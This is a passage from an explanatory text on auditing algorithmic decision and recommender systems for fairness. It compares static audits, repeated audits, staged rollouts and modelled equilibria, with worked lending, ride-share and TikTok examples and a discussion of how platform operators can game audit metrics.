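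TikTok's algorithm may have changed, but there are other possible explanations. The available videos had changed, and about one in four was now an advertisement. The audit method had changed too, partly because Mosnar and colleagues corrected what they saw as flaws in the earlier designs. When they later requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, so the recommender system may never have used them. In that case, the weaker effect of following would partly be a measurement error.

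Without the videos that the earlier accounts saw, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the content and how much from the algorithm. Creators supply most of that content, so this largely means that nobody can tell whether participants or the platform caused the change. The automated accounts followed a script, but the recommender system also learns from millions of real users, whose habits may have changed.

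### Separating the platform's part from the participants'

An auditor with access to the system can separate the two by saving both the rule and the data. In the earlier lending example, the lender tightens its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, and applicants who previously reported honest scores learn to raise them by up to 0.3. The auditor applies each threshold to applications from before and after the change. The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points.

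| | Applications from before | Applications from after |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 24 | 25 |
| New threshold | 16 | 25 |

The new threshold reduces the gap by 8 points on the old applications, and the applicants' response then adds 9. A comparison of the two static audits shows only the net rise, from 24 to 25 points.

The result depends on the order of the steps. If the auditor changes the applications first, behaviour adds 1 point and the new threshold adds nothing, because everyone who could reach 0.8 has done so and the old threshold would now approve the same people. The auditor should report both versions, because changing the threshold first measures the effect the new rule would have had if nobody had responded, while changing the applications first measures the immediate effect of restoring the old rule.

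Outsiders can seldom repeat an algorithm's old decisions. X has published much of the code for its recommender system, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the code selects posts. They found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X hasn't released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some non-public data, and Bekavac and Mayer think this access may extend to code. But to repeat an old decision, an auditor would also need the model and settings in use at the time.

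### What looking ahead can add

The main argument for equilibrium evaluation is that a static audit can favour the wrong system, such as the stricter threshold in the lending example.

A static audit can also lead a regulator to reject a system whose gap would have closed. US regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers who gradually become qualified, the lender at first approves 50 percent of one group and 32 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.64, so it fails the test. If behaviour follows the model, the ratio rises above 0.8 after 11 rounds and then approaches 1.

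Forecasts can also expose cosmetic fixes, such as the equal split of shared requests in the two-driver example, which removed only the gap the audit measured.

### People harmed before the gap closes

Equal treatment in the thirtieth round does not help a borrower whom the lender rejected in the third. If 1,000 people from each group apply in every round, the second group receives about 2,840 fewer approvals than the first over the first 20 rounds, but an audit that measured only the equilibrium would show no gap.

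The best reply is that the auditor can add up the gap over the rule's expected lifetime and compare the total with that of an alternative. Suppose the alternative has a constant gap of 10 points. Its total is lower than the first rule's for the first 30 rounds and higher from the 31st. If people adapt monthly, the first rule has the smaller total after about two and a half years. If they adapt yearly, this takes 31 years, which is longer than most lenders keep a rule.

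This comparison treats all shortfalls as equally serious, which may be wrong. A borrower may recover from a missed loan, but a patient who dies waiting for a transplant can't benefit from a fairer system later. A regulator could limit the gap in any single round as well as the total.

### Whose assumptions?

A forecast also depends on what the auditor assumes about payoffs and learning. Small changes in demand reversed the conclusion in the two-driver game, and different assumptions about families' beliefs did the same in New Haven. A company could use this uncertainty to dispute any unfavourable result.

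But an official who relies on a static audit to judge a system's future also assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The transplant forecasts were explicitly based on that assumption and still misjudged the size of some groups' gains. An auditor can run a model under many assumptions and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. If none do, the model has at least shown that the static result is an unsafe guide to later outcomes. The auditor would still have to convince a court or regulator that the range of assumptions was wide enough, and there is no agreed standard for that.

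### Operators who pick the flattering answer

If a system has several possible equilibria, its operator can present the one with the smallest gap. A platform in the two-driver example might predict that the drivers will take turns, which would make the average gap zero.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a similar problem with safety audits. Suppose a regulator limits the average harm score of the posts a platform shows to children, using software that scores each post from 0 to 1. The platform can keep showing a harmful post and change its caption until the score drops. In their invented catalogue of posts, each harmful item comes in two versions, one scoring 0.85 or more and the other 0.15 or less. If the limit is 0.20, the platform can show only harmful posts and still pass by choosing the low-scoring versions.

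Their solution is to publish in advance which versions count as equivalent, and give every version the highest score that any of them receives. Changing the caption then makes no difference. They prove that

share of harmful posts shown ≤ average score / α + e

where α is the lowest score that any harmful item receives after this correction, and e is an upper limit on the share of posts shown that the auditor has labelled wrongly. In the example α is 0.85 and e is zero, so a platform with an average score of 0.20 can show at most 23.5 percent harmful posts. When Burnat and Davidson simulated a platform that chose whatever benefited it most within the limit, the actual share was 7.4 percent.

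The guarantee holds whatever the operator's motives, so it is useful when those motives are unknown. But it is easy to weaken. If the software gives every version of one harmful item a score of only 0.05, the formula allows up to 400 percent, which is no limit. A single harmful version wrongly labelled as safe can also defeat the guarantee, because the platform can show that version to everyone. The average error rate across all labels is therefore not a safe value for e.

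An auditor can treat equilibria in the same way by judging a system on the largest gap in the range. The operator then gains nothing by arguing for a favourable equilibrium, unless it can show that the unfavourable ones won't occur. In the two-driver game, the auditor would judge the platform on a gap of 1 ride, whichever outcome the platform predicted.

The operator might still influence the inputs, for instance by overstating what drivers earn in quiet areas. Burnat and Davidson's model leaves out bargaining over the audit's rules, manipulation by users, and content versions that aren't on the published list. Their tests use no data from a real platform. Their guarantee limits harmful exposure, not the difference between groups. If the limit is 23.5 percent for both girls and boys, the gap between them could still be as large as 23.5 points.

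A harmful practice may also fall outside what an audit measures. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, but its definition of an ad covers only content that the platform is paid to promote. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, compared three pairs of simulated teenage and adult TikTok accounts over ten days. They found no sign that TikTok matched official ads to the teenagers' interests. But promotional videos from creators and brands matched those interests five to eight times as strongly as official ads matched the adults' interests, and the match was strongest for videos that weren't labelled as advertising.

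Creators contributed to this result by leaving out the labels, and TikTok's recommender system contributed by matching the videos to each viewer. Solarova and colleagues don't show that anyone intended to get round the law. An auditor who checked only official ads would have found TikTok compliant.

### Equal results at unequal cost

Two groups can reach the same selection rate at equilibrium because one works much harder for it. Suppose a lender eventually approves half of each group and approval is worth 1 to everyone. In group A, half of those approved needed coaching, which cost them 0.1 each. In group B, everyone approved needed coaching, which cost them 0.6 each. The gap in approval rates is zero, but after coaching costs the average member of group A gains 0.475 and the average member of group B gains 0.2.

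An auditor can meet this objection by comparing what people gain after subtracting the money and effort they spend on adapting. This requires little extra work, because a model of adaptation already needs estimates of both. A static audit based on approval records would miss them even if everyone had finished adapting. The estimates are the weak point, since few auditors can pay people to change their behaviour to find out how hard it is, as researchers did in Kenya. Converting effort into money also raises problems, because for a parent with two jobs, giving up an evening for coaching may be a far greater burden than the fee.

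### Judging present treatment

An applicant can reasonably object to how a tool treated her, regardless of how it affects later applicants. Much of the law reflects the same view. The four-fifths rule compares actual selection rates, and in New York an employer with enough historical data can't use test data instead. Test data would presumably include a model's output.

An auditor therefore can't replace the required calculation with an equilibrium evaluation, but could add one. New York City law requires an audit to include a test for disparate impact but allows it to include more, and the city's rules describe their calculations as a minimum. The Digital Services Act goes further, because a platform can hardly assess the risks of its service without considering how users and creators will behave.

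If forecasts only supplement current audits, an auditor could warn that a system that passes today will become unfair. The drawback is that the auditor couldn't excuse a system that fails today on the grounds that its gap will close. A regulator might still consider the forecast when choosing a remedy, for example by requiring close monitoring instead of withdrawal. The company would then have to show that the gap was closing on schedule.

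### Four ways to run an audit

The designs below can all use the same fairness measure, but they differ in when the auditor applies it and how much they rely on a model.

| Design | Data needed | Cost | How an operator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static audit | One set of decisions, with each person's group | Lowest | Choose a favourable period, or pool data from other employers |
| Repeated audits | The same, with dates, software versions and saved inputs | Moderate, but recurring | Improve the published measure without improving treatment |
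| Staged rollout | Results by group, in places with and without the new rule | High, and slow | Start in the easiest places, or give them extra help |
| Modelled range of equilibria | People's options, payoffs, costs and beliefs | High at first, lower for later updates | Supply misleading inputs |

Repeated audits need the right timing, since a yearly audit would probably miss the eight weeks in which Uber drivers' pay adjusted to a fare change. The auditor should also pick the dates, because a platform could pick ones that hide a gap. If two groups of drivers take turns having the better zone for six months each, the platform can choose the weeks around the switch and report no gap. Repeating an audit can take months even when the method already exists. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine months of working time on their TikTok study, partly because the earlier researchers' code was missing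 or incomplete.

In a staged rollout, the operator introduces the new rule in some places before others. Each place has to be a whole city or region, because drivers who compete for the same passengers affect one another's earnings. Suppose the earnings gap falls from 8 to 3 percent in the cities with the new rule and from 8 to 6 percent in the others. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, since the gap would probably have fallen by 2 points without the rule. Where a staged rollout is possible, it is the most convincing of the four designs because it measures real adaptation without a model of learning.

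The auditor should choose the cities at random and wait at least one adaptation time before drawing conclusions. Even then, drivers who expect the trial to end may not change their habits, and others may respond by moving in from neighbouring cities, which would contaminate the comparison. A staged rollout also exposes people to a rule that may be unfair, so the auditor should agree in advance on the size of gap at which the rollout would stop.

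### Modelling a range of equilibria

An auditor who can't run a trial, or wants to decide whether one is safe, could model the range in these steps:

1. Fix the groups, the fairness measure, the averaging period and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results.
2. Run a static audit, and save the data and the version of the system.
3. List who can respond and what each of them can do. Include the operator if it will retrain the system.
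4. Estimate what each option pays and costs, as a range. Use records where they exist, and ask participants how they think the system works.
5. Compute the smallest and largest gaps across all coarse correlated equilibria. Allow for the regret that each group is likely to have left.
6. Repeat this for the whole range of payoffs, and test other kinds of behaviour, such as imitation or acting on mistaken beliefs.
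7. Simulate the path to see how long adaptation takes and what happens to each group on the way.
8. Publish the assumptions and the predicted range, then compare them with what happens after launch.

In the two-driver game, the fourth step can decide the result. Suppose the largest acceptable gap is 2 rides in either direction, and the busy zone has between 6 and 9 requests an evening. Across those levels of demand, the gap after no-regret learning could be anywhere from −2.5 to +4, so the auditor can't approve the system. If better records show that there are never more than 7 requests, the range shrinks to between −2 and +2, and the system passes.
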